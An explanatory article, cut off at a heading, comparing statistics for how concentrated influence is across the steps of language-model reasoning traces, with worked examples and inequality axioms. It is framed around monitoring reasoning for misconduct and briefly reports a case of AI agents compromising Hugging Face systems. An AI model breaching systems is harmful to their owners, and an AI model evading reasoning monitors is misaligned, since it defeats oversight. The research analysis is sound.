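# Measuring how concentrated influence is in AI reasoning traces: which summary statistics are sound

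## Reasoning traces, influence scores and the numbers that summarise them

Influence concentration is the degree to which a few steps in a language model's written reasoning account for most of that reasoning's effect on what comes after. Researchers score the influence of each step, then summarise the scores in one number. A high number suggests that a person or program could check the reasoning by looking at only a few steps. Several such statistics are in use, and the best known, the Gini coefficient, comes from the study of income inequality. Some of these statistics change even when the reasoning stays the same.

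A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before giving an answer. In it the model may restate the problem, try a method, drop it, check a sum and start again. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty traces from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes one at a time.

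Some of those sentences matter far more than others. In one trace, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit's leading zero does not count. At sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the right answer, 19. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13. In much of the remaining text, the model carries out or checks the plan from that sentence.

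### Chunks and scores

Before scoring a trace, researchers divide it into chunks, each of which receives one score. Bogdan and colleagues used sentences, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, divided traces every 16 tokens regardless of grammar, so that no chunk would show a larger effect merely for being longer and so that others could reproduce the divisions. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, scored single tokens. An average trace from *Thought Anchors* therefore yields 144 scores when divided into sentences, 263 when divided every 16 tokens and 4,208 when divided into single tokens.

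An influence score usually measures how different the later reasoning or the answer would be if a chunk of the trace were missing, hidden or replaced. Bogdan and colleagues replace a sentence with one of different meaning, let the model continue, and compare its final answers with those it reaches from the original sentence. Chang leaves the text unchanged and blocks the model's access to a chunk at a few decision points. A positive score from this method means that the chunk pushed the model's predictions towards the path the trace took, and a negative score means that it pushed them away from that path.

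Other papers use "importance" more loosely or more strictly. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) give each step a yes-or-no label, counting it as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. Shen and colleagues measure how far a weaker and a stronger model disagree about the next token. The places where the models disagree most are not necessarily the places where the text most affects what follows. The same formulas can summarise both kinds of score, but the summaries mean different things.

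### Why anyone paying for monitoring would care

A monitor is a person or a model that reads a trace to detect errors or misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the trace can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's retrospective analysis indicated that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

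Processing the whole of a long trace can be prohibitively expensive, though. Yan and colleagues faced this problem when they trained their monitor, because the relevant evidence may be anywhere in the trace. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, likewise count cost among the factors that decide whether a monitor is practical. Some of the monitors they compare read the entire transcript so far each time the agent produces a message, so in a run with forty agent messages they read the opening instruction forty times.

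A monitor might need to read less of a trace if influence is concentrated. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences. If 5% of them held most of the influence, a monitor could start with those seven. If influence were perfectly even, any seven sentences would hold about 5% of it, and ranking the sentences would not help. Anyone buying monitoring therefore has reason to find out which case is closer to the truth.

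Chang says the scores are concentrated enough to give a "compact, auditable shortlist" of segments to inspect. Bogdan and colleagues hope the scores will allow more precise debugging of reasoning failures. Nikankin and colleagues see finding the important steps as a way to help establish whether an answer depends on the reasoning at all. These are uses in research and auditing, and none of the three papers describes a deployed monitor that reads only the highest-scoring steps. The OwlSight monitor of Yan and colleagues does process long traces in pieces, but during training it selects those pieces by their position and its own suspicion scores, not by influence. Scoring influence by generating 100 new continuations for every sentence also takes far more computation than reading the trace once.

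### The formulas, worked on six scores

Chang gives a small example that is easy to follow by hand. The model LFM2.5-1.2B is asked how many values a complex number *c* can take if a cubic polynomial has three distinct roots *r*, *s* and *t*, and multiplying each root by *c* leaves the polynomial unchanged. Chang lists scores for chunks 0 to 5 as the top contributing chunks, so the full trace may well contain more. The calculation below treats these six as the whole trace.

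Write $s_1, \dots, s_N$ for the scores of the $N$ chunks. Because scores can be negative, Chang takes absolute values before computing concentration. The influence share of chunk $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |s_j|}.$$

The shares are never negative and they add up to 1. Here the absolute scores add up to 6.9180.

| Chunk | Part of its text | Score | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
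| 0 | "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem" | 2.2185 | 32.1% |
| 1 | "Let c be a complex number" | 0.7457 | 10.8% |
| 2 | "such that for every complex number z" | −0.0450 | 0.7% |
| 3 | the left side of the polynomial equation | −0.4079 | 5.9% |
| 4 | "We need to find the number" | 3.0206 | 43.7% |
| 5 | "of distinct possible values of c" | 0.4803 | 6.9% |

None of the six influential chunks in this table contains a clever step. In all of them the model is still introducing or restating the question, and an opening filler phrase holds almost a third of the influence. Chang reads chunk 4 as the moment when the model turns the equation into a constraint on the roots, but its text contains only the end of the equation and the start of the task.

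**The Lorenz curve.** Max Lorenz published this curve in 1905 to describe the distribution of wealth. To draw it for a trace, sort the shares from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}$, and keep a running total:

$$L\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}, \qquad L(0) = 0.$$

The horizontal axis shows the fraction of chunks counted so far, starting with the weakest, and the vertical axis shows their combined share of the influence. Straight lines join the points. For the six scores, the running totals are 0.7%, 6.5%, 13.5%, 24.3%, 56.3% and 100%, so the weaker half of the chunks has 13.5% of the influence. Equal shares would give a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the shares, the further the curve falls below it.

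**The Gini coefficient.** This is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Shen and colleagues write it out for token scores, and in terms of shares their formula becomes

$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\,p_{(i)}.$$

With six chunks, the multipliers $2i - N - 1$ run −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5. Applied to the sorted absolute scores they give

$$-0.2250 - 1.2237 - 0.4803 + 0.7457 + 6.6555 + 15.1030 = 20.5752.$$

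Dividing by $6 \times 6.9180 = 41.5080$ gives $G = 0.496$. The area under the curve is 0.2522, and $1 - 2 \times 0.2522$ also gives 0.496.

The Gini coefficient can also be interpreted without a curve. It is half the average gap between the absolute scores of two chunks drawn at random with replacement, divided by the average absolute score. Here the average gap is 1.14 and the average absolute score is 1.15, so two randomly drawn chunks differ, on average, by about as much as the average score itself.

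Zero means equal shares. Shen and colleagues give the maximum as 1, reached when a single token holds all the influence, but their formula gives only $1 - 1/N$ in that case. The difference is negligible for thousands of tokens, but with six chunks the maximum is 0.833.

**Top-k and top-p% shares.** The top-*k* share adds up the *k* largest shares:

$$T_k = \sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N} p_{(i)} = 1 - L\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right).$$

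The top-k share is a single point on the Lorenz curve, counted from the most influential chunk instead of the least. In the example, the top chunk holds 43.7% of the influence and the top two hold 75.7%. This statistic comes closest to describing a shortlist, since it gives the share of influence held by a fixed number of chunks.

The top-*p*% share sets the length of the list to *p*% of the chunks, so $k = pN/100$, which is rarely a whole number. Five per cent of six chunks, for example, is 0.3 of a chunk. Rounding up to one chunk gives a top-5% share of 43.7%, whereas reading the value off the Lorenz curve gives 13.1%. On a trace of 263 chunks, whether one uses 13 or 14 chunks seldom matters much. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of statistic to training, computing the fraction of the total absolute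 learning signal that falls on the top 10% of tokens.

**Entropy and normalised entropy.** Shannon entropy comes from information theory, where it measures uncertainty. Applied to influence shares, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a chunk with zero share contributes nothing. If one chunk holds all the influence, $H$ is 0. If all chunks hold equal shares, $H$ takes its largest possible value, $\ln N$. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, $H / \ln N$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any trace with at least two chunks. In the example $H = 1.352$ and $\ln 6 = 1.792$, so the normalised entropy is 0.754. The scale runs opposite to that of the Gini coefficient: here a high number means that influence is spread out.

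Some authors express the spread as an **effective number** of chunks. One version, $e^H$, is the number of equally influential chunks that would have the same entropy, which is 3.86 for the six scores. A second version, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, uses squared shares, which gives the largest chunks more weight, and comes to 3.19. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* divides this second version by the number of tokens and calls the result an effective-sample-size ratio. For these six chunks, that ratio would be 0.53.

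All these statistics describe only how influence is divided, not how much of it there is. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports the amount as score density, the mean absolute score. Doubling every score in the example raises this mean from 1.15 to 2.31 but leaves every share unchanged. A trace in which no chunk has much effect can therefore have the same Gini coefficient as one in which several chunks change the answer.

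### What should move the number?

Chang reports a median Gini coefficient of 0.499 for LFM2.5-1.2B over 24 traces, almost the same as the 0.496 of the six chunks above. This similarity doesn't establish that influence in those traces is typically as concentrated as it is here, because the coefficient also depends on how a trace is divided and measured. It could change if the model wrote a hundred more chunks that affected nothing, if Chang cut the text every 8 tokens instead of every 16, if the minus signs on chunks 2 and 3 were taken into account, or if the same trace were measured again with a little random error. Some of these changes affect how much a monitor would have to read, while others affect only how the scores are recorded. Which changes to a trace, or to the way it is measured, should affect a concentration statistic?

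## How influence is scored and what concentration has been reported

Which summary statistics are sound depends partly on what the influence scores measure. Researchers produce these scores in several quite different ways, and four properties of the scores affect any concentration statistic. The unit is the kind of chunk scored. The sign, if the procedure keeps it, shows the direction of a chunk's influence. The zero point is the situation in which a chunk scores exactly zero. The noise is whatever would change the score if someone measured the same trace again.

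The zero point is the easiest of these to overlook. The Gini coefficient, influence shares and entropy all divide by the total score, so they mean little unless a score of zero stands for no influence. For example, chunks with scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a Gini coefficient of 0.22. Adding 10 to each score lowers the coefficient to 0.04, although the gaps between the chunks stay the same. Influence shares and entropy also shift toward an even spread.

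### Rerunning the model from each sentence

To score a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues have the model write 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. In the first set, the model often paraphrases the original sentence, and those runs can't be used to measure the effect of leaving it out. The researchers therefore turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep only the runs whose replacement sentence has a cosine similarity to the original below 0.8. This cut-off is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so roughly half of all runs pass.

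They compare the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let $Q(a)$ be the fraction of the remaining runs without the sentence that end in answer $a$, and $P(a)$ the fraction of runs with the sentence that do. The score is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_a Q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}.$$

Suppose the model answers 19 half the time and 20 half the time without a certain sentence, and answers 19 in 90% of runs with it. The sentence's score is then 0.51. The score would also be 0.51 if the model answered 19 in only 10% of runs with the sentence. KL divergence is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model to the correct answer and one that leads it away can get the same score. A score of zero means the distribution of answers is the same with and without the sentence.

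The noise comes from sampling. Two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so even a sentence with no effect tends to score a little above zero. The noise is worse for sentences that the context nearly determines, such as a line of arithmetic, because few of their replacements differ enough to pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores vary a great deal when fewer than about ten runs pass it. If an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, the formula gives infinity. Zero counts therefore need some correction, which affects the largest scores, and these matter most for concentration.

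The researchers also leave out the end of each trace, from the point where the model gives the same answer in more than 98% of reruns. That makes sense for finding important sentences, but keeping the ending would lengthen the run of scores near zero.

The same reruns can produce signed scores, so whether influence has a sign depends on how the runs are summarised. Bogdan and colleagues take the probability that a later sentence appears, in some wording, when an earlier one is present, and subtract the probability that it appears when the earlier one has been replaced. One of their problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a book. A planning sentence adds 0.39 to the probability of the step that begins the count, while a sentence that adds up the 4s subtracts 0.22 from the probability of a later recheck.

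### Where attention goes

The concentration statistic in *Thought Anchors* is kurtosis, and it describes the model's attention. Language models contain many attention heads, components that give each new token a set of weights over the earlier tokens and so determine which of them it draws on. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues average these weights by sentence and then work out how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, counting only pairs at least four sentences apart. This gives one value $a_i$ for each of the $N$ sentences. With mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

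$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so rare, extreme values count heavily. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one sentence received all the attention, the kurtosis would be about 142 in a trace of 144 sentences and about 998 in a trace of 1,000, so the maximum depends on the number of sentences. Adding a constant to every value leaves the distances from the mean, and therefore the kurtosis, unchanged. This means kurtosis doesn't need a meaningful zero, but it also doesn't measure what share of the total the top sentences hold.

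Bogdan and colleagues use kurtosis to find what they call receiver heads, which direct most of their attention to a few sentences. A head's kurtosis is fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, although randomly chosen heads already reach 0.45.

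In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the most attended sentences receive 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads as they do in its base model, which has not had the reasoning training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows no such difference, and the researchers call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". These 16 heads are also the most extreme of 1,920, so they are weak evidence of how concentrated attention is in the model as a whole. High attention does not prove influence either, so the paper also uses interventions.

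### Hiding or deleting part of a finished trace

Instead of rerunning the model, researchers can keep the finished text, remove the model's access to one part of it, and check how its predictions for the rest change, which takes less compute. In their third method, Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to a sentence and measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block at every later token. They then take the logarithm of each divergence and average over the tokens of each later sentence.

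The logarithm turns a divergence of 1 into 0 and a divergence of 0.01 into −4.6, so the weakest effects end up with the largest absolute values. This preserves the ranking of sentences but would invalidate a Gini coefficient. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the published code for *Thought Anchors* omits the logarithm, even though the paper specifies it. Two people could therefore get very different influence shares if one followed the paper and the other used the code.

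Chang's method, DRTC, blocks access at eight decision points in the trace, called pivots, where the model's next token seems uncertain or its reasoning seems about to change direction. It scores a token higher when the next-token probabilities are spread out, when the two most likely candidates are close, and when the model's predictions in the five tokens before differ from those in the five tokens after. The pivots are the eight highest-scoring tokens that lie at least four tokens apart.

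At each pivot, Chang hides one earlier 16-token chunk from the model, in every layer and every attention head, and records how its predictions at that token change. The predictions form a long list of log probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. The difference between the lists at the first and last pivots defines the direction in which the reasoning travelled. The effect $\delta_{k,i}$ of chunk $i$ at pivot $k$ is the part of the change that lies along this direction. The chunk's final score is a weighted sum over the pivots:

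$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} u_k\, w_{k,i}\, \delta_{k,i}.$$

The weight $u_k$ is larger for pivots with higher pivot scores. The weight $w_{k,i}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the contribution of chunks that do little to support the model's preferred token at that pivot. Effects keep their signs when summed, so a chunk that pushes strongly forwards at one pivot and strongly backwards at another can have a total near zero.

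Before adding up the effects, Chang rescales them within each pivot, using their median and median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), and clips extreme values. This kind of scaling usually subtracts the median. If Chang's does too, a chunk scores zero when its effect is typical for that pivot, and a chunk with no effect can receive a sizeable score.

An invented example shows how rescaling and clipping scores can change their Gini coefficient. Five chunks with effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 have a Gini coefficient of 0.53. Subtracting the median of 0.3 and taking absolute values raises it to 0.67. Dividing by the median absolute deviation, 0.1, does not change it, and clipping the results at 5 lowers it to 0.49. The final scores in DRTC combine eight pivots, so the shift in a real trace could be quite different.

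Influence also depends on a chunk's position, because a chunk near the start of a trace can affect all eight pivots and one after the last pivot can affect none. Chang finds that chunks next to a pivot have, on average, two to three times the influence of chunks at least five places away. This may well reflect how reasoning works, since nearby text is often the most relevant, but it means that the choice of pivots partly determines which chunks stand out.

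The procedure involves no random sampling. The model writes each trace by always picking its most probable token, and running the scoring twice gave identical results. The analyst's choice of settings can change the scores, however. Rankings of chunks made with four pivots instead of eight have a median correlation of only 0.34 with the original rankings, and those made with twelve have a median correlation of 0.73. Changing the spacing between pivots or the size of the comparison windows matters much less, with median correlations of 0.90 or more.

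Chang gives the fullest report of concentration, covering four small models on the same 24 problems and one of those models on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. All values are medians over traces.

| Model | Problems | Gini coefficient | Share of top chunk | Top-5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 24 | 0.499 | 7.6% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 24 | 0.539 | 7.1% | 24.1% |
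| Ministral-3-3B | 24 | 0.574 | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24 | 0.584 | 9.6% | 28.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 500 | 0.586 | 8.9% | 20.9% |

The abstract describes influence as "sharply concentrated" based on the 24-problem figures. The appendix calls the same figures "moderately concentrated" and notes that they are well short of extreme values, such as a Gini coefficient far above 0.8. The appendix's description is better, since a Gini coefficient of 0.5 would result if half the chunks shared all the influence equally and the other half had none. The top 5% of chunks hold about five times their even share, but more than 70% of the influence is in the rest of the trace.

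Chang adds that the values are enough to reject the idea that everything matters equally. That test is easy to pass, since scores containing only random error would also be unequal. The paper also calls the weights of the eight pivots "concentrated", but their median entropy is between 2.05 and 2.08 depending on the model, which is at or near the 2.08 that eight equal weights would give.

*Local Causal Attribution* uses a method called AttriCoT, which deletes text instead of merely hiding it. AttriCoT splits the trace wherever the model left a blank line. If this gives more than 100 passages, it merges neighbours until 100 remain. Each of these passages is a unit, as is each sentence of the original question and each passage of the final answer. AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, runs the shortened text through the model once, and checks how probable each later unit has become. In the standard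 version, the score for a pair of units is the drop in the later unit's average log probability per token when the earlier one is deleted.

A positive score means that the earlier unit made the later one more likely, a negative score means that it made the later one less likely, and zero means that deleting the earlier unit left the later one exactly as probable as before. Repeating the calculation should give practically the same result, because nothing is sampled. However, the deletion leaves a text that the model did not write, so some of the measured drop may come from the gap itself, for example from a pronoun that no longer refers to anything.

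The result is a table of scores with a row for every earlier unit and a column for every later one. *Local Causal Attribution* computes the normalised entropy of the absolute scores in each column, which measures how many earlier units a passage depends on. Chang's Gini coefficient measures how unevenly influence is spread over the chunks that exert it. The two measures can easily differ. If every passage depended only on the one just before it, each column would be as concentrated as possible, but all the passages except the last would exert about the same influence.

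A trace also has no single entropy, because each later passage has its own. The paper plots these values along the trace for four models and five sets of problems. DS-Qwen3-8B generally has the highest entropy, meaning the most diffuse dependence, followed by Qwen3-8B. In most cases, entropy stays level or rises slowly through the trace and then drops sharply at the end, so the closing passages depend on relatively few earlier ones. On the mathematics and logic problems, entropy also starts high and soon falls.

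Even a fairly low entropy can correspond to many passages. For a passage with 100 predecessors, a normalised entropy of 0.75 would mean an effective number of 32.

DS-Qwen3-8B also writes the longest traces, and *Local Causal Attribution* reports that normalising only partially corrects for length. The average size of the scores ranges from 0.226 for DS-Qwen-14B on school word problems to 0.015 for DS-Qwen3-8B on graduate-level science questions, and tends to be lower where traces are longer. As in DRTC, influence is strongest at short distances. It falls steeply over the first few passages and then flattens into a long tail.

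### Altering the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, leave each step in place but change its numbers slightly. In one example, they change a fraction's numerator from 1 to 4. They then stop the trace right after the changed step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the answer it reached after its full reasoning, whether or not that answer is correct.

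They do this twice for each step. With the preceding steps intact, the difference between the original and the altered step shows whether the step is necessary. They then alter the numbers in all the preceding steps as well and repeat the comparison, which shows whether the step can lead to the answer without reliable support. Calling these two differences $N$ and $S$, the True Thinking Score is

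$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right).$$

If the original step raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9 in an intact context and from 0.1 to 0.2 in an altered one, its score is 0.2. Zhao and colleagues ignore the signs of these changes because they want to measure how far the model relies on a step, and it can rely on a mistaken step as heavily as on a sound one. They take absolute values before averaging, so opposite effects cannot cancel as they can in DRTC. Random errors cannot cancel either, which pushes scores upwards.

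A score of zero means that altering the numbers in a step made no difference, but the step may still have had influence. A step such as "let me try another method" contains no number to alter, so its score depends on how the software handles such steps. Scores are noisy because the new numbers are chosen at random, and turning 1 into 2 might mislead the model less than turning it into 4.

Forcing an early answer can miss steps that lead to the right answer only later. When Bogdan and colleagues tried it, calculations scored highest, and the method missed the decisive change of plan at sentence 13 of their base-16 example because the model still could not give the right answer at that point. A similar effect may help explain why Zhao and colleagues find higher scores, on average, towards the end of a trace.

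For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the reported mean score is about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3, and 2.3% score above 0.7.

These three numbers set a minimum for the top share. With a mean of 0.03, the scores of 100 steps add up to 3 on average. Of those 100 steps, the 2.3 that score above 0.7 contribute at least 1.61, and the 4.1 that score between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute at least 1.23. The top 6.4% of steps therefore account for at least 95% of the total, and the Gini coefficient is at least 0.88. If the mean was rounded down from 0.035, these minimums fall to 81% and 0.75. Either way, influence is far more concentrated here than in any of Chang's results.

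However, these figures pool the steps of all the problems. If the model relies on its written steps for some problems and hardly at all for others, the pooled scores will look more concentrated than the scores within a typical trace. A reader checking one trace needs the figure for single traces.

Zhao and colleagues also count the steps that score 0.005 or less, which they call decorative. On MATH, these make up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Unlike influence shares, these counts depend on the absolute size of the scores.

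### Comparing two models token by token

The highest Gini coefficient in this literature comes from Shen and colleagues, who do not remove or change any text. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, writes a solution. At every token they compare its probabilities for the next token, $p_b$, with those of a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, written $p_r$. The score is the cross-entropy

$$s_t = -\sum_{y} p_b(y)\,\ln p_r(y),$$

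where $y$ runs over the vocabulary. It is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one considers unlikely. The score is never negative, and for a given text it is always the same. The text itself varies, because the small model samples its tokens at random, and the researchers draw eight solutions per problem.

The Gini coefficient averages 0.936 over six sets of mathematics problems. It would have the same value if 64 of every 1,000 tokens shared all the disagreement equally and the rest had none. The strongest disagreements come early, most often about 5% of the way through the text. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two models comes from a small number of decisions, many of them about planning.

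But the score can be above zero even when the models agree, because cross-entropy is the sum of the small model's uncertainty and its divergence from the large model. If both models gave the same two tokens a probability of one half each, they would agree perfectly, but the score would be 0.69. The score is zero only if both models are certain of the same token.

Much of a written solution is highly predictable, such as the second half of a long word or the closing bracket of a formula. Those tokens will score close to zero, which alone produces a high Gini coefficient. Shen and colleagues observe that the tokens with the most disagreement are largely those where the small model is most uncertain, and take this as support for their measure. Some of that overlap follows from the definition of the score, which includes the uncertainty. They mention an alternative, the reverse KL divergence,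 which subtracts the uncertainty and whose Gini coefficient would be easier to interpret.

### The reported values side by side

| Work | Unit | Sign | What zero means | Main source of noise | Concentration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentence | Never negative | Same answers with and without the sentence | Random sampling of reruns | Kurtosis, for attention heads only |
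| Chang | 16 tokens | Signed | No effect or a typical effect, depending on the scaling | Choice of pivots | Median Gini 0.50 to 0.59; top-5% share 21% to 28% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning step | Dropped | New numbers leave the answer equally probable | Random choice of new numbers | 6.4% of steps above 0.3; 2.3% above 0.7 |
| *Local Causal Attribution* | Passage between blank lines, at most 100 | Signed, but dropped for the entropy | Deletion leaves the later passage equally probable | Side effects of deletion | Normalised entropy for each later passage, as curves |
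| Shen and colleagues | Token | Never negative | Both models certain of the same token | Random sampling of the text | Mean Gini 0.936 |

The two Gini coefficients in the last column aren't directly comparable, because they differ in what they measure, in the models and problems behind them, and in whether effects could cancel before anyone took absolute values. The higher value for Shen and colleagues therefore doesn't establish that influence is much more concentrated in their traces than in Chang's. The difference in text unit alone could account for part of the gap, since cutting a text into smaller pieces tends to raise the coefficient. The other three rows don't contain a Gini coefficient for influence.

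Only Chang gives values that share a method and a unit, and even these can be hard to interpret. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the median Gini coefficient is almost the same on 24 problems (0.584) as on 500 (0.586), but the median top-5% share is about a quarter lower on the larger set, at 20.9% compared with 28.4%. Whether influence is less concentrated in the larger set therefore depends on which statistic is used.

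## What a concentration statistic should do

The Gini coefficient and the top-5% share disagree for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and more data can't settle a disagreement between two formulas. It is better to start by deciding how a sound statistic should respond to simple changes in the scores, then check each formula against those requirements, or axioms. Economists began doing this for incomes in 1920, and engineers later applied their axioms to signals.

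Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$ be the absolute scores of a trace, and let $S(c)$ be a concentration statistic that rises as influence becomes more concentrated.

| Axiom | Condition | Change to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | $S$ is the same for every ordering of $c_1, \dots, c_N$ | The same scores come in a different order |
| Scale invariance | $S(\alpha c) = S(c)$ for every $\alpha > 0$ | Every score doubles |
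| Transfer principle | $S(\dots, c_i - \alpha, \dots, c_j + \alpha, \dots) < S(c)$ if $c_i > c_j$ and $0 < \alpha < (c_i - c_j)/2$ | A stronger chunk loses some influence to a weaker one |
| Cloning | $S(c, c) = S(c)$ | The whole list of scores occurs twice |
| Rising tide | $S(c_1 + \alpha, \dots, c_N + \alpha) < S(c)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, unless all scores are equal | Every chunk gains the same amount |
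| Bill Gates | For each $i$ there is a $\beta > 0$ such that $S(\dots, c_i + \beta + \alpha, \dots) > S(\dots, c_i + \beta, \dots)$ for every $\alpha > 0$ | One score, already large, keeps growing |
| Babies | $S(c, 0) > S(c)$ | The trace gains a chunk with no influence |

The nicknames in the last three rows appear in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* by Hurley and Rickard (2008). Engineers call concentration "sparsity". A signal is sparse if a few of its numbers hold most of its energy.

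### From incomes to reasoning traces

Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, defined inequality as the total welfare a population would have if its income were divided equally, divided by the welfare it actually has. Nobody knew exactly how welfare depends on income, so he looked for principles that would hold regardless and used them to test the existing measures.

The first was the principle of transfers: inequality falls when a richer person gives money to a poorer one, provided the gift does no more than reverse their positions. For a trace, the equivalent is to compare two possible sets of scores. In Chang's six-chunk example, moving 0.5 from the strongest chunk to the fourth-weakest lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.496 to 0.448.

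Dalton found that a popular measure, the average distance from the mean, fails this test. It would not change if a government paid for "additional comforts for millionaires" by taxing people whose incomes were just above the mean. Top-*k* and top-*p*% shares have a similar flaw, because a transfer between two chunks inside the top group, or between two outside it, leaves the share unchanged. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* makes the same criticism of ratios between the average incomes of two parts of a population, which never change in the wrong direction after a transfer but sometimes don't change at all.

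Dalton did not accept scale invariance. On his definition, raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality, because a given relative gap reduces welfare less when everyone is richer. Later economists mostly chose scale invariance. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, points out that scale invariance is appealing when only the currency changes. The same argument applies to influence scores that use logarithms. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every KL divergence by 1.44, and that should not change how concentrated the influence looks.

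Dalton's two remaining principles became rising tide and cloning. He argued that adding the same amount to every income reduces inequality (rising tide), and that increasing the number of people at every income level in the same proportion leaves it unchanged (cloning). Papers in this literature usually leave symmetry unstated, since it means only that inequality doesn't depend on who receives which income. The Bill Gates and babies axioms came much later, from Rickard and Fallon's 2004 work on speech signals.

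### Four axioms imply the other three

A statistic that satisfies symmetry, scale invariance, the transfer principle and cloning must also satisfy the last three properties in the table, so those three need no separate argument.

Dalton gave the argument for rising tide in a footnote. Suppose two chunks with scores of 1 and 3 gain 4 points between them. If they gain in proportion to their scores, they end at 2 and 6, and a scale-invariant statistic doesn't change. If they gain equally, they end at 3 and 5. Transferring 1 point from the stronger chunk to the weaker would also turn 2 and 6 into 3 and 5, so the statistic must fall.

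Hurley and Rickard prove the Bill Gates axiom from the same two assumptions. Suppose two chunks score 1 and 3. Moving half the weaker chunk's score to the stronger one gives 0.5 and 3.5. This reverses a transfer from strong to weak, so concentration rises. Doubling both scores then gives 1 and 7 without changing the statistic. The net effect is that only the stronger chunk's score has grown. The formal condition includes the constant $\beta$ because growth in a weak chunk may make the scores more even until that chunk overtakes the others.

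The proof for added zeros also needs cloning. Hurley and Rickard start with any list $c$ of $N$ scores and proceed as follows.

1. Make $N+1$ copies of the list. By cloning, the statistic doesn't change.
2. Break up one copy. Divide each of its scores $c_i$ into $N$ equal parts and give one part to each of the other $N$ copies of the same chunk. Each gift goes from a chunk to one at least as strong, so each is a transfer in reverse and the statistic rises.
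3. The result is $N$ lists whose scores are all $(N+1)/N$ times the original, plus $N$ zeros. Multiply everything by $N/(N+1)$. By scale invariance, the statistic doesn't change.
4. What remains is $N$ copies of $c$ and $N$ zeros, or $N$ copies of the list $(c, 0)$. By cloning, the statistic equals $S(c, 0)$.

Since the statistic rose at step 2 and stayed the same at the other steps, $S(c, 0) > S(c)$. For example, if the scores are 1 and 3, the first step gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. Redistributing the last pair's total among the other scores in proportion to their size gives 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0. Multiplying by two thirds then gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, which is two copies of 1, 3, 0. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 for the original pair and 0.5 with the zero added.

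This result means that any statistic that obeys the transfer principle, scale invariance and cloning will give a model a higher concentration score for writing a paragraph that affects nothing. An analyst who wants to avoid this has to give up one of the three principles, usually cloning.

### Which formulas pass

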